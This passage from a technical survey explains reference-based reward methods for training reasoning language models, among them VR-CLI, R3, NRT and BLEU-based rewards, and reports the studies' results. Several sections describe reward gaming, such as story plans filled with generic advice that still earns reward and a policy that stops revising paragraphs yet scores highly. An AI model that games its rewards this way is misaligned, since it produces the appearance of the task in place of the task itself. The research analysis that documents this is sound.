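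Their other suggestion is that a model can do some of its reasoning inside its layers while it processes a long answer, whereas an answer of two or three tokens is too short for this. A proof is also itself reasoning. When the program scores the tenth line of a reference proof, the policy can see the first nine, so a trace can help only with what those lines don't reveal. If so, the few tokens that depend on the trace get lost among hundreds that don't, and some later methods give such tokens more weight. Kwiatkowski and colleagues propose training on answers of intermediate length to see where traces stop being useful.

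### A longer run did better

JEPO did beat supervised fine-tuning in its original experiments on proofs. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that training ran about ten times as long as theirs. It also used 128 questions per update for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, compared with their 8, and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with their 10⁻⁵.

These differences could well matter. If traces help only a little with proofs, a small batch may hide the benefit in noise, and a learning rate 25 times as high could make the policy stop writing traces before it has learned to write better ones. Tang and colleagues also kept a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the main long-answer runs in the other study lacked. Their models were also larger, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was decisive.

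It's also unclear how much of JEPO's lead came from reasoning, although its outline-like traces suggest that some reasoning remained. Neither team graded any proofs, so the collapse shows only that the 3B models did not need a trace to predict a human's proof. They might still need one to write a correct proof of their own.

### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

Reasoning traces can survive even when the references are much longer than proofs. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) used book chapters averaging about 2,500 tokens as references. The policy reads a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons about this material and ends with a detailed plan. A second model, a frozen copy of the starting model, writes the chapter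 from the same material and the plan.

The reward is called VR-CLI, short for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. It measures how much the plan lowers the generator's perplexity on the real next chapter. With x for the story material, a for the plan and y for the real chapter, the improvement in percent is

I = 100 · (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x))

If the perplexity falls from 20 to 19.8, I is 1. Over 2,500 tokens, that drop makes the chapter about 80 billion times as probable. Perplexity is calculated per token, so chapter length doesn't make the reward vanish.

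Gurung and Lapata turn the improvement into four levels of reward: 0 below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 at 2% or more. The low first threshold matters because, before training, plans made the 7B generator's perplexity 0.06% worse on average. The traces in the proof experiments also made the references harder to predict at first.

In this set-up, however, the policy gains nothing by dropping the plan, because an empty plan barely changes perplexity and earns 0, the same as a harmful one. VR-CLI also has no reference-answer term, and the generator is frozen, so the policy can't raise its reward by learning to imitate the books directly and has to write better plans. The 7B model's combined reasoning and plan averaged 777 words before training and 796 afterwards. Its output did become less original, with the share of three-word sequences that didn't occur in the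 story material falling from 61% to 30%.

Tang and colleagues say VR-CLI is similar to JEPO without its reference-answer term. That version of JEPO did worse on proofs. A method without this term loses the easy gains of supervised fine-tuning, but any remaining gains must come from the trace or the plan.

### What readers thought of the chapters

Gurung and Lapata collected 30 novels, nearly all from 2024, so that the books were unlikely to be in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books. For the evaluation, they took five chapters from each of four unseen books and asked people who work in creative writing to choose between two generated versions, with one judgment per pair. The table gives the percentage of choices that favored the 7B model trained with VR-CLI.

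| Criterion | Against no plan | Against an untrained planner | Against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 | 89.5 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 | 89.5 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| Development | 52.9 | 66.7 | 89.5 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 | 88.9 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 | 90.0 |

Only the comparison with the untrained planner isolates the effect of training, and it is not very strong evidence. Winning 11 of 17 decided comparisons would give the reported 64.7%, and a fair coin comes up heads at least 11 times in 17 about one time in six. The overall preference over chapters without a plan is harder to attribute to chance. Oddly, though, planning helped creativity and language a lot but did little for plot and characters.

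The large lead over supervised fine-tuning is weak evidence for VR-CLI, because that baseline was poor. The fine-tuned generator repeated itself badly, and in 85% of choices readers preferred even the untrained generator without a plan over it. Gurung and Lapata suspect that the fine-tuned generator overfitted the small dataset. In preliminary tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to anything a model had written.

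The reward was only loosely related to what readers liked. Across 60 comparisons, the rank correlation between a plan's improvement score and the readers' preference was 0.33. With the smaller 3B model, training helped less, and readers preferred the untrained planner's chapters for creativity and language.

In a later paper from the same group, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) report that VR-CLI training often led to repetitive reasoning full of generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. The traces were still long, but some had little to do with the story. Generic advice can earn a reward because it makes almost any published chapter slightly more probable.

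Their remedy is to subtract part of the improvement that the same plan brings to a randomly chosen chapter from another book:

reward = I(real chapter) − 0.5 · I(chapter from another book)

A generic plan that improves both chapters by 1% now gets a reward of 0.5, while a specific plan that improves only the correct chapter by 1% gets 1. All plans in a group are scored against the same random chapter, so none has an advantage by chance. Training with this contrastive reward nearly tripled the ratio of distinct words to total words in the final plans, from 0.046 to 0.136. In the reasoning before the plan, the ratio rose only from 0.072 to 0.087.

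Traces also stayed long with the new reward. They averaged 832 tokens before training and 721 after, while the average reward rose from 0.07 to 0.67. In a new round of pairwise judgments, with 20 for each pair of methods, readers again ranked the trained planner's chapters above the untrained planner's.

The same paper also suggests that shorter traces don't always mean lost reasoning. Its main method, LiteReason, lets the policy replace some written steps with continuous vectors that a small added network produces. Traces then averaged only 193 tokens, yet the policy kept 69% of the reward gain from ordinary training. But on the proofs, nothing replaced the missing text, and the models predicted the references no better than models that had never been trained to reason about them.

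## Which words of a long reference show whether the reasoning helped?

In a reference answer of several hundred tokens, most tokens have about the same probability whatever reasoning trace comes before them. The policy can predict a closing bracket or the end of a set phrase from the surrounding text alone. Only a few tokens depend on the reasoning, and their influence on the reward can shrink as the reference gets longer. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call this effect dilution in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, and they counter it by giving more weight to the tokens whose probability differs most from trace to trace.

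### How a trace that gives up can score higher

One of their training tasks is to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments, with a human revision as the reference. For one paragraph, they sampled 16 outputs and ranked them by hand. In one trace, the policy correctly worked out that a section had moved earlier in the paper and planned the resulting changes, though it left out the section numbers. In another, it gave up. Averaging over the whole reference gave the second trace the higher reward.

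The reversal came from a single token, the "2" of a section number, which was less probable after the better trace. The three tokens that reflected reasoning quality were "gives", "existing" and a full stop. None of them looks important on its own, so a list of keywords could not have picked them out in advance.

Xu and colleagues estimate that such tokens usually make up about 2 to 3% of a reference, and often less than 1% in legal contracts. For a revised paragraph of average length (258 tokens), 2 to 3% is five to eight tokens. They made this rough estimate by inspecting tens of questions by hand and looking for tokens whose probability varied noticeably with the quality of the outputs.

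They also give a scaling argument. Suppose that one of t tokens is informative, and that its probability is higher by δ after a good trace. The others only fluctuate at random, with a standard deviation of s. In the average over all tokens, the good trace gains δ/t. If the fluctuations are independent, they partly cancel, which leaves noise of about s/√t. The ratio of signal to noise is then

(δ/t) / (s/√t) = δ / (s√t)

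If the fluctuations are positively correlated, they no longer cancel as the reference grows, and the ratio falls in proportion to 1/t. The table shows both cases for δ = 0.5 and s = 0.05.

| Tokens in the reference | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio, independent fluctuations | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, correlation of 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

GRPO can't repair this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that standard deviation now consists mostly of noise.

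The argument depends on the number of informative tokens staying fixed as the reference grows. If they always made up 2.5% of the text and their likelihoods all rose together after a good trace, the signal in the average would not shrink. Independent noise would still cancel, so longer references would give a clearer reward. Real references probably fall between these two cases. Xu and colleagues point out that once the first informative token is in place, the later ones become easier to predict, so a long reference contains fewer separate clues than its count of informative tokens suggests.

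Averaging log-probabilities makes the problem worse, because a tenfold drop in the probability of a very unlikely token outweighs an informative token's rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The unlikely token may be one that the policy would have replaced with a synonym.

In a simulation with references of 25 to 750 tokens, advantages based on the mean log-probability tracked the informative tokens worst. The mean probability did better, and the new reward did best, especially when fewer than a tenth of the tokens were informative. Xu and colleagues chose in advance which simulated tokens carried information and how they varied, so the simulation mostly illustrates the argument rather than testing it.

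### Weighting tokens by how much they vary

The new reward is called R3, short for Reasoning Reflection Reward. Write pᵢⱼ for the probability of reference token j after trace i, and σⱼ for the standard deviation of that probability across the rollout group. The reward for trace i is

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · clip(pᵢⱼ, 0.05, 0.85), with wⱼ = exp(ωσⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ωσₖ)

The weights wⱼ add up to 1, and ω controls how strongly they favour variable tokens. At ω = 0, every token counts equally. The clipping limits, which are approximate, remove small changes both in tokens that the policy already predicts reliably and in tokens that are improbable after every trace, usually because the policy would have worded the reference differently.

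Suppose the reference is "Section 2 reviews existing work", with one token per word. In trace A, the model plans the right revision but omits the section number. It gives up in trace B and plans a wrong revision in trace C. The example uses invented probabilities and sets ω to 2.

| Token | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
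| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| reviews | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| existing | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| work | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

These probabilities lead to the following rewards:

| Reward | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.506 | 0.518 | 0.416 |
| Average after clipping | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| R3 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.372 |

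Plain averaging puts B ahead. Clipping treats "Section" as equally probable after all three traces, which leaves A and B tied. The weights then put A ahead, because "reviews" has a larger weight than "2". Under GRPO, A's advantage rises from +0.57 to +0.82 and B's falls from +0.83 to +0.58.

The result depends on the other traces in the group. Without trace C, "2" and "reviews" would vary equally, and A and B would tie. If the traces had disagreed more about the section number than about the verb, "2" would have received the larger weight. R3 finds the tokens that depend on the trace, which may not be the ones that depend on good reasoning.

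The weighting is also fairly mild. The standard deviation of a probability can't go much above 0.5, and Xu and colleagues set ω between 1 and 2, so one token can weigh at most about 2.7 times as much as another. In a 258-token reference, eight informative tokens would go from 3% of the total weight to at most 8%. Xu and colleagues warn that an ω above 4 concentrates the weight on a tiny subset of tokens. The formula wouldn't do that with standard deviations this small, so their program may rescale them first.

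Like RLPR, R3 has no reference-answer term. Its update changes only the probabilities of the 30 to 50% of trace tokens where the policy's next-token prediction was least certain.

### Results on four tasks

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the first three datasets below and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on the fourth. They sampled 16 outputs per question.

| Dataset | Task | Average reference length (tokens) | Measure |
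|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRev | Revise a paragraph of a scientific paper | 258 | Win rate |
| RaR-Medicine | Answer a medical question | 116 | Win rate |
| ContractNLI | Decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements | 1,204 | Macro-F1 |
| FinQA | Calculate a figure from financial data | 6 | Accuracy |

The win rate is how often o4-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the trained model's answer better than the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement. Macro-F1 gives each of the three possible labels a score that accounts for both missed and false labels, then averages the three scores. All the trained models in the next table used GRPO.

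| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Word overlap with the reference (correctness on FinQA) | 40.8 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Mean probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Scores on written criteria | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 | – |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
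| R3 with gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| Full method (R3, gates and question filter) | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

Xu and colleagues label the mean log-probability row "VeriFree", which is misleading because VeriFree's reward is the product of the token probabilities. The row's 49.5% on ParaRev is therefore not evidence about VeriFree as Zhou and colleagues designed it. The "RLPR" row is closer to the original RLPR, but it leaves out the question filter.

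R3 beat the mean probability by 3.5 points on ParaRev but by only 0.3 on FinQA, where a six-token reference leaves little room for dilution. ParaRev has about 2,400 test paragraphs, so the choice of paragraphs alone is unlikely to explain the gap there. A second training run could still give a different gap, and Xu and colleagues report no error bars.

Part of the gain comes from clipping. On ParaRev, clipping alone raised the win rate from 54.3% to 55.1%, and adding the weights raised it to 57.8%. On RaR-Medicine, clipping added 1.1 points and weighting 0.8. On FinQA, neither made a notable difference.

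The effect on training speed is larger. The table shows how many steps the mean-probability reward took to reach its best score and how many R3 took to reach that score.

| Dataset | Mean probability | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRev | 288 | 96 |
| RaR-Medicine | 256 | 128 |
| ContractNLI | 320 | 208 |
| FinQA | 384 | 320 |

Xu and colleagues describe this as two to three times faster on the first three datasets, but it is only 1.5 times faster on ContractNLI. Without gates and filtering, performance eventually collapsed with both rewards, slightly earlier with R3.

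For the ParaRev win rate, the judge also saw the human revision and was told to choose the candidate that best reflected its changes. A high win rate therefore means that the model made edits like the human's, which may not be the only good ones. The win rate doesn't simply measure how much of the human's wording the model copied. The full method raised ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, only from 56.4% to 61.7%. Training directly on ROUGE-L raised it to 77.2%, but the judge preferred the starting model's revisions to these.

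Access to the references alone can't explain the gains either. Supervised fine-tuning on the same human revisions lowered the ParaRev win rate to 43.1%. Distillation, in which the model learned from the much larger Qwen3-235B, reached 53.6%. Xu and colleagues also took the models trained on RaR-Medicine and tested them on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. The 14B model improved from 48.7 to 49.3 and a 4B model from 42.8 to 44.9, so some of the benefit carried over, though not much for the 14B model.

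The models kept reasoning in these runs, whereas reasoning disappeared when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on proofs. On ParaRev, outputs including the trace grew from about 900 tokens to 1,900 with the full method and to 1,700 with the mean probability. The absence of a reference-answer term may help preserve reasoning, as it may have with VR-CLI. But Qwen3-14B is also larger than the models in the proof experiments and could already reason at length.

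### When the policy stops revising

Training on ParaRev with R3 alone sometimes produced a policy that made no revisions and still earned high rewards. In one such run, the policy's randomness fell to almost nothing after a short period of exploration, so it stopped trying alternatives.

This probably happens because a human revision keeps many of the original paragraph's words. A trace that concludes "no changes needed" makes all those words probable, while one that plans a wrong edit makes some of them improbable. Until the policy finds good edits, leaving the paragraph unchanged is the safest way to get a high reward. R3 can't penalise the unchanged paragraph, because the program replaces the policy's answer with the reference before scoring. Comparing traces within a group doesn't help if all 16 lead to an unchanged paragraph, because GRPO scales up even slight differences between their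 rewards.

Xu and colleagues prevent this with checks called rubric gates. A language model reads the question and the reference and writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria that any correct answer must meet. It then checks the answers in the rollout group against them. If every answer fails the basic requirements, the program discards the whole group, so its traces don't affect the policy. Questions from discarded groups return in later passes through the data. The model that writes and checks the criteria is the same one that serves as the fixed point of comparison during training, so the gates don't require a stronger outside judge.

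The gates discarded 19.6% of groups on ParaRev and raised the win rate from 57.8% to 61.6%. On ContractNLI, where the answers are structured lists of labels and quotations, they added only 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of writing comprehensive criteria for that format.

Using the criteria as part of the reward worked much worse. When Xu and colleagues weighted R3 and a graded criteria score equally, the win rate fell to 54.6% on ParaRev and 52.1% on RaR-Medicine, below R3 alone, and the policy again stopped revising. This may be because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If all the answers in a group are unchanged copies, they get the same low criteria score, which the subtraction cancels out. Differences in R3 then still determine the update, whereas a gate would prevent the update altogether.

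Xu and colleagues compare these figures with the full method's 63.7% and 57.6%, but the full method also filters questions. The fairer comparison is with the results for R3 with gates alone, 61.6% and 56.1%, which still leave gaps of 7 and 4 points.

The policy also learned to meet more of the criteria on questions it had not seen in training, going from 46.2% to 81.4% of them on ParaRev and from 51.7% to 77.6% on RaR-Medicine. The criteria come from the reference answers, so these figures partly measure agreement with the content of those answers.

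The question filter uses the same idea as R3. Before training, the starting model writes a group of traces for every question, and the filter scores each question by how much the most variable tenth of the reference's tokens varies across those traces. Training then uses mainly the questions with the highest scores, 18% of the total on ParaRev and 16% on RaR-Medicine. Xu and colleagues got worse results when they trained on the unfiltered data. Their filter raised R3's ParaRev win rate from 57.8% to 59.8%, compared with 58.6% for a filter like RLPR's, which averages the variation over all tokens. On RaR-Medicine, the two filters differed by half a point.

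### Weaker references and unsplit outputs

Good human references are expensive, so Xu and colleagues repeated the training with references written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. The evaluation judge chose the best of four candidates for each question. All figures are win rates against the starting model.

| Answers | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's references themselves | 58.9 | 56.5 |
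| Model trained on Claude's references | 57.4 | 55.1 |
| Model trained on the original references | 63.7 | 57.6 |

The method still works with weaker references but improves the model less, and the trained model's outputs are nearly as good as the references it learned from. On ParaRev, some of the drop in improvement may come from the judge, which compares every candidate with the human revision and so favours a model trained on human revisions.

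Another test kept the policy's own answer and scored the reference after both the trace and that answer. R3 without gates or filter then reached 57.5% on ParaRev, compared with 57.8% using the trace alone, and 54.3% on RaR-Medicine, compared with 54.2%. Since including the answer seems to work as well as using the trace alone, R3 can be used with models that don't mark where their reasoning ends. The result also makes it harder to describe R3 as a measure of reasoning specifically, because it rewards any preceding text that makes the variable parts of the reference more probable, including a draft of the answer.

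### Weighting the words that were hard to begin with

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, choose the weights differently. Their method, Native Reasoning Training (NRT), measures how hard each reference token is to predict without any reasoning and gives hard tokens more weight. If bⱼ is the probability of token j when the trace is empty, and cⱼ its probability after a trace, the reward before normalisation is

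R(z) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ, with wⱼ = 1/bⱼ or wⱼ = −log bⱼ

After each training step, the program replaces the frozen model that supplies bⱼ with the updated policy, so a token loses weight once the policy can predict it without a trace. As in RLPR, a trace earns a reward only if it does better than an empty one.

The two formulas differ most for very improbable tokens. The next table shows how much a trace gains by raising one token's probability from its baseline. The last column applies R3's clipping without its weights.

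| Change in probability | Gain with 1/b | Gain with −log b | Gain with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 9.0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 8.0 | 1.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

With 1/b, a token that remains very unlikely can matter more than one the trace has made almost certain. Xu and colleagues treat such tokens as mismatches of style and clip their changes away, so the two approaches rest on opposite assumptions about whether these tokens carry information. The logarithmic weight is much closer to R3 in practice, because it gives most of the credit to the token that went from unlikely to likely. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

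Unlike R3, NRT has a reference-answer term, which trains the policy to write each reference token with a strength of wⱼcⱼ. If the trace changes nothing, wⱼ = 1/b makes this strength 1 for every token, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the same case, wⱼ = −log b makes it greatest for tokens with a probability of about 0.37 and small for tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

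Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 examples from a general instruction dataset, whose reference answers averaged 416 tokens. They also tested a third version of NRT that uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n token probabilities. The figures are their averages over nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
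|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Product | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Mean probability | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| NRT, geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| NRT, 1/b | 38.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| NRT, −log b | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

The averages for the Llama models are about two points higher than the mean of the nine scores Wang and colleagues list, but the ranking is the same either way. All three versions of NRT beat the older rewards on every model. But weighting hard tokens may not be the reason. The geometric mean, which has no such weights, did best on Mistral and beat the 1/b version on the larger Llama model. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' statement that the weighted versions consistently did best.

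The older rewards were also at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues implemented them with NRT's normalisation instead of their original recipes, and the references were far longer than the short answers that Zhou and colleagues designed the product reward for.

With the mean-probability reward, both Llama models' traces soon became short and repetitive, while all three versions of NRT kept them long. Wang and colleagues explain that easy tokens dominate a plain average, so an almost empty trace can get nearly as much reward as a useful one. The same dilution may have contributed to the loss of reasoning on proofs. Since NRT trains the policy on the reference too, a reference-answer term evidently doesn't have to destroy the trace.

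Better prediction of the hard tokens did not always mean better answers. The 1/b version raised the probability of the hardest reference tokens by up to 15% compared with supervised fine-tuning, while the geometric mean version barely raised it. Yet the geometric mean version scored higher on the benchmarks with two of the three models.

In one example, the question is when Louis Braille died and the reference is "1852". The supervised model gave this answer a probability of 31%. The 1/b model's trace repeated the date several times and quoted what it presented as a Wikipedia snippet. After this trace, the probability was 50%. The model trained on the mean probability wrote "March 6, 1852" in its trace, the right year but the wrong day, and the probability of "1852" fell to 4%.

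## What is rewarded when the produced answer is compared with the reference text?

A similarity reward scores the policy's own answer, so the policy can lose reward for wording a correct answer differently from the reference. Metrics that count shared words can give individual answers badly wrong scores. Training with one of these metrics has still worked better than such errors suggest, mainly by teaching models to follow instructions.

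### Counting shared words

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. Write p₁ for the share of single words that match, p₂ for the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. If the answer has c words and the reference has r,

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4), with B = 1 if c > r, and B = exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

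B is the brevity penalty. Without it, a policy could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

ROUGE-L comes from summarisation. It looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, a common version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (c + r)

Suppose the reference is "The drug does not lower blood pressure in healthy adults". The table compares one false answer with two correct ones.

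| Answer | Correct? | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug does lower blood pressure in healthy adults" | No | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| "Blood pressure in healthy adults does not fall with the drug" | Yes | 9/11 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| "Healthy adults who take the drug see no fall in blood pressure" | Yes | 7/12 | 3/11 | 0/10 | 0/9 | 0 | 0.36 |

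Both metrics rank the false answer first, because leaving out "not" breaks only a few of the matching sequences. If these three answers formed a rollout group with BLEU as the reward, GRPO would give the false one an advantage of +1.06. The third answer has a BLEU score of 0 because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference and BLEU multiplies the four shares. Many implementations smooth the shares so that one zero doesn't make the whole score zero.

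BLEU can also use several references, counting a sequence if it occurs in any of them. Adding "Healthy adults who take the drug have no drop in blood pressure" as a second reference raises the third answer from 0 to 0.55. The false answer stays at 0.67. More references can raise the scores of correct paraphrases, but they can't remove a match that a false answer already has.

Embedding metrics are more tolerant of wording. The embeddings of the two texts are vectors u and v, and their cosine similarity is

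cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore applies the idea to individual tokens, each with a vector that depends on its context. Such metrics can recognise that "fall" and "drop" mean nearly the same thing. But two sentences that differ only by "not" share their topic and almost all their words, so their vectors may still be close.

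### Earlier attempts in translation and summarisation

Researchers used word-overlap scores such as BLEU as rewards long before the current methods. Supervised training makes the next word of a reference more probable, which isn't the same as raising BLEU, and BLEU has no gradient to train a network on directly. Minimum risk training addressed this by lowering the expected loss over possible outputs, with the metric as the loss. Policy-gradient methods sampled outputs and reinforced those with high scores. MIXER, a 2016 algorithm, combined reinforcement learning on BLEU with supervised training.

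*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and lists its problems as noisy gradients, unstable training and worse text. It was also doubtful that a higher score meant better text for readers, since evaluations from 2006 onwards found that BLEU and similar metrics agree poorly with human judgments of translations, summaries and answers to questions.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless returned to BLEU. They credit their better results to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. They varied the models and references but used the same algorithm, GRPO, in every experiment.

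### How often BLEU agrees with people

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They collected new reference answers from other language models and checked how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score. They compared BLEU with two reward models, which are networks that learn from human choices to predict which answer people will prefer and need no reference.

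| How the preferred answer was predicted | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72 |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

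The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, so BLEU trails it by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 889 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. A fairer measure of BLEU's value is its 9-point lead over always choosing the longer answer. The reward models lead that baseline by about 12 points.

The benefit of several references may be smaller than it looks, since one good reference already gives over 72%. Chang and colleagues started with references from Gemini and DeepSeek and added Claude's fourth, so some of the improvement could come from better references rather than more of them.

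BLEU does better here than in the blood pressure example because the two answers come from different models and often differ in more than one word. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer matched the reference in its heading for each language and its correct figure of 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, and the other answer scored 0.10. BLEU combined with a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that they measure different qualities.

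In a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because equivalent expressions can look quite different. The program that splits text into words for BLEU may also handle equations badly.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. People wrote 45% of these answers, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's output had the lowest BLEU and trained three models on them with GRPO, sampling eight outputs per prompt. The table shows averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

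| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own post-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

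The random reward is an important control because other researchers had found that Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward is random, since training brings out habits they already have. On instruction following, the random reward raised the 7B model's result by one point and lowered the 3B model's by more than four, so BLEU's gains must come from the BLEU scores themselves.

BLEU nearly matches the reward model on the 7B model, trails it on the 3B model and is slightly ahead on Llama. With the same number of training steps, supervised fine-tuning did better than BLEU on both Qwen models, by almost four points on the smaller one. Comparing BLEU with a single supervised pass through the same 5,000 examples makes BLEU look better than it should, because BLEU trained for 1,250 steps and a single pass takes far fewer. BLEU training also has to generate eight outputs per prompt,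 which supervised fine-tuning does not.

Two co-authors, who did not know which model had written which answer, also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5%.

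Training with BLEU may make answers slightly more factually accurate than training with a reward model. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks them against web search results. On three sets of questions, the search results supported 63.9%, 84.9% and 49.4% of the BLEU-trained model's claims, compared with 56.0%, 81.6% and 45.0% for the model trained with the reward model. A reference contains specific names and figures, and BLEU rewards an answer for repeating them. VeriScore does not check whether the claims answer the question.

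BLEU also takes little compute. The implementation used in training was about eight times as fast as the 8B reward model, and a faster one would have been almost 50 times as fast.

### Hard prompts and references of the right length

The choice of prompts mattered more than whether the reward came from BLEU or a reward model. With 1,000 training prompts instead of 5,000, the 7B model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 38.8 on those of medium difficulty. After training on the easiest prompts, it averaged 33.4, slightly worse than before training.

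A likely reason is that prompts were classed as "hard" when the starting model's output shared little with the reference, often because it did not do the task. When asked for four headlines about bio-energy, the base model produced a programming exercise with some Korean text. In a group of such outputs, any real attempt at headlines gets a higher BLEU score, so the policy learns to follow the instruction. On easy prompts, all the outputs already resemble the reference, so their BLEU scores differ mostly because of wording, and GRPO magnifies these small differences.

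Chang and colleagues conclude that a reward model is less sensitive to difficulty, because its 7B result hardly changed when the reward model selected the hard prompts. That test compares two sets of hard prompts, so it can't show how the reward model would do on easy ones. On Llama, using the prompts selected by the reward model lowered the average from 31.6 to 27.8.

The source of the references mattered too. These averages are for the 7B model after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts.

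| References from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, but training on its references brought almost no improvement. Length is the most plausible cause. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training. The brevity penalty therefore applied to nearly everything the policy wrote, and long references contain many details that no output mentions. In the comparison with users, BLEU's agreement with them fell steeply as the difference in length between references and answers grew (correlation −0.78).

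Using a stronger model to write the references made little difference, as those from the small Llama model were almost as useful as Claude's. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between how well a model's references agree with users and how well they work in training, but with only five models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

### PrefBERT, a metric trained on ratings

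One can train a small network to compare an answer with a reference instead of using a fixed formula. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built such a metric, PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. It has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the reward model they compared it with. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, which they describe as human ratings.

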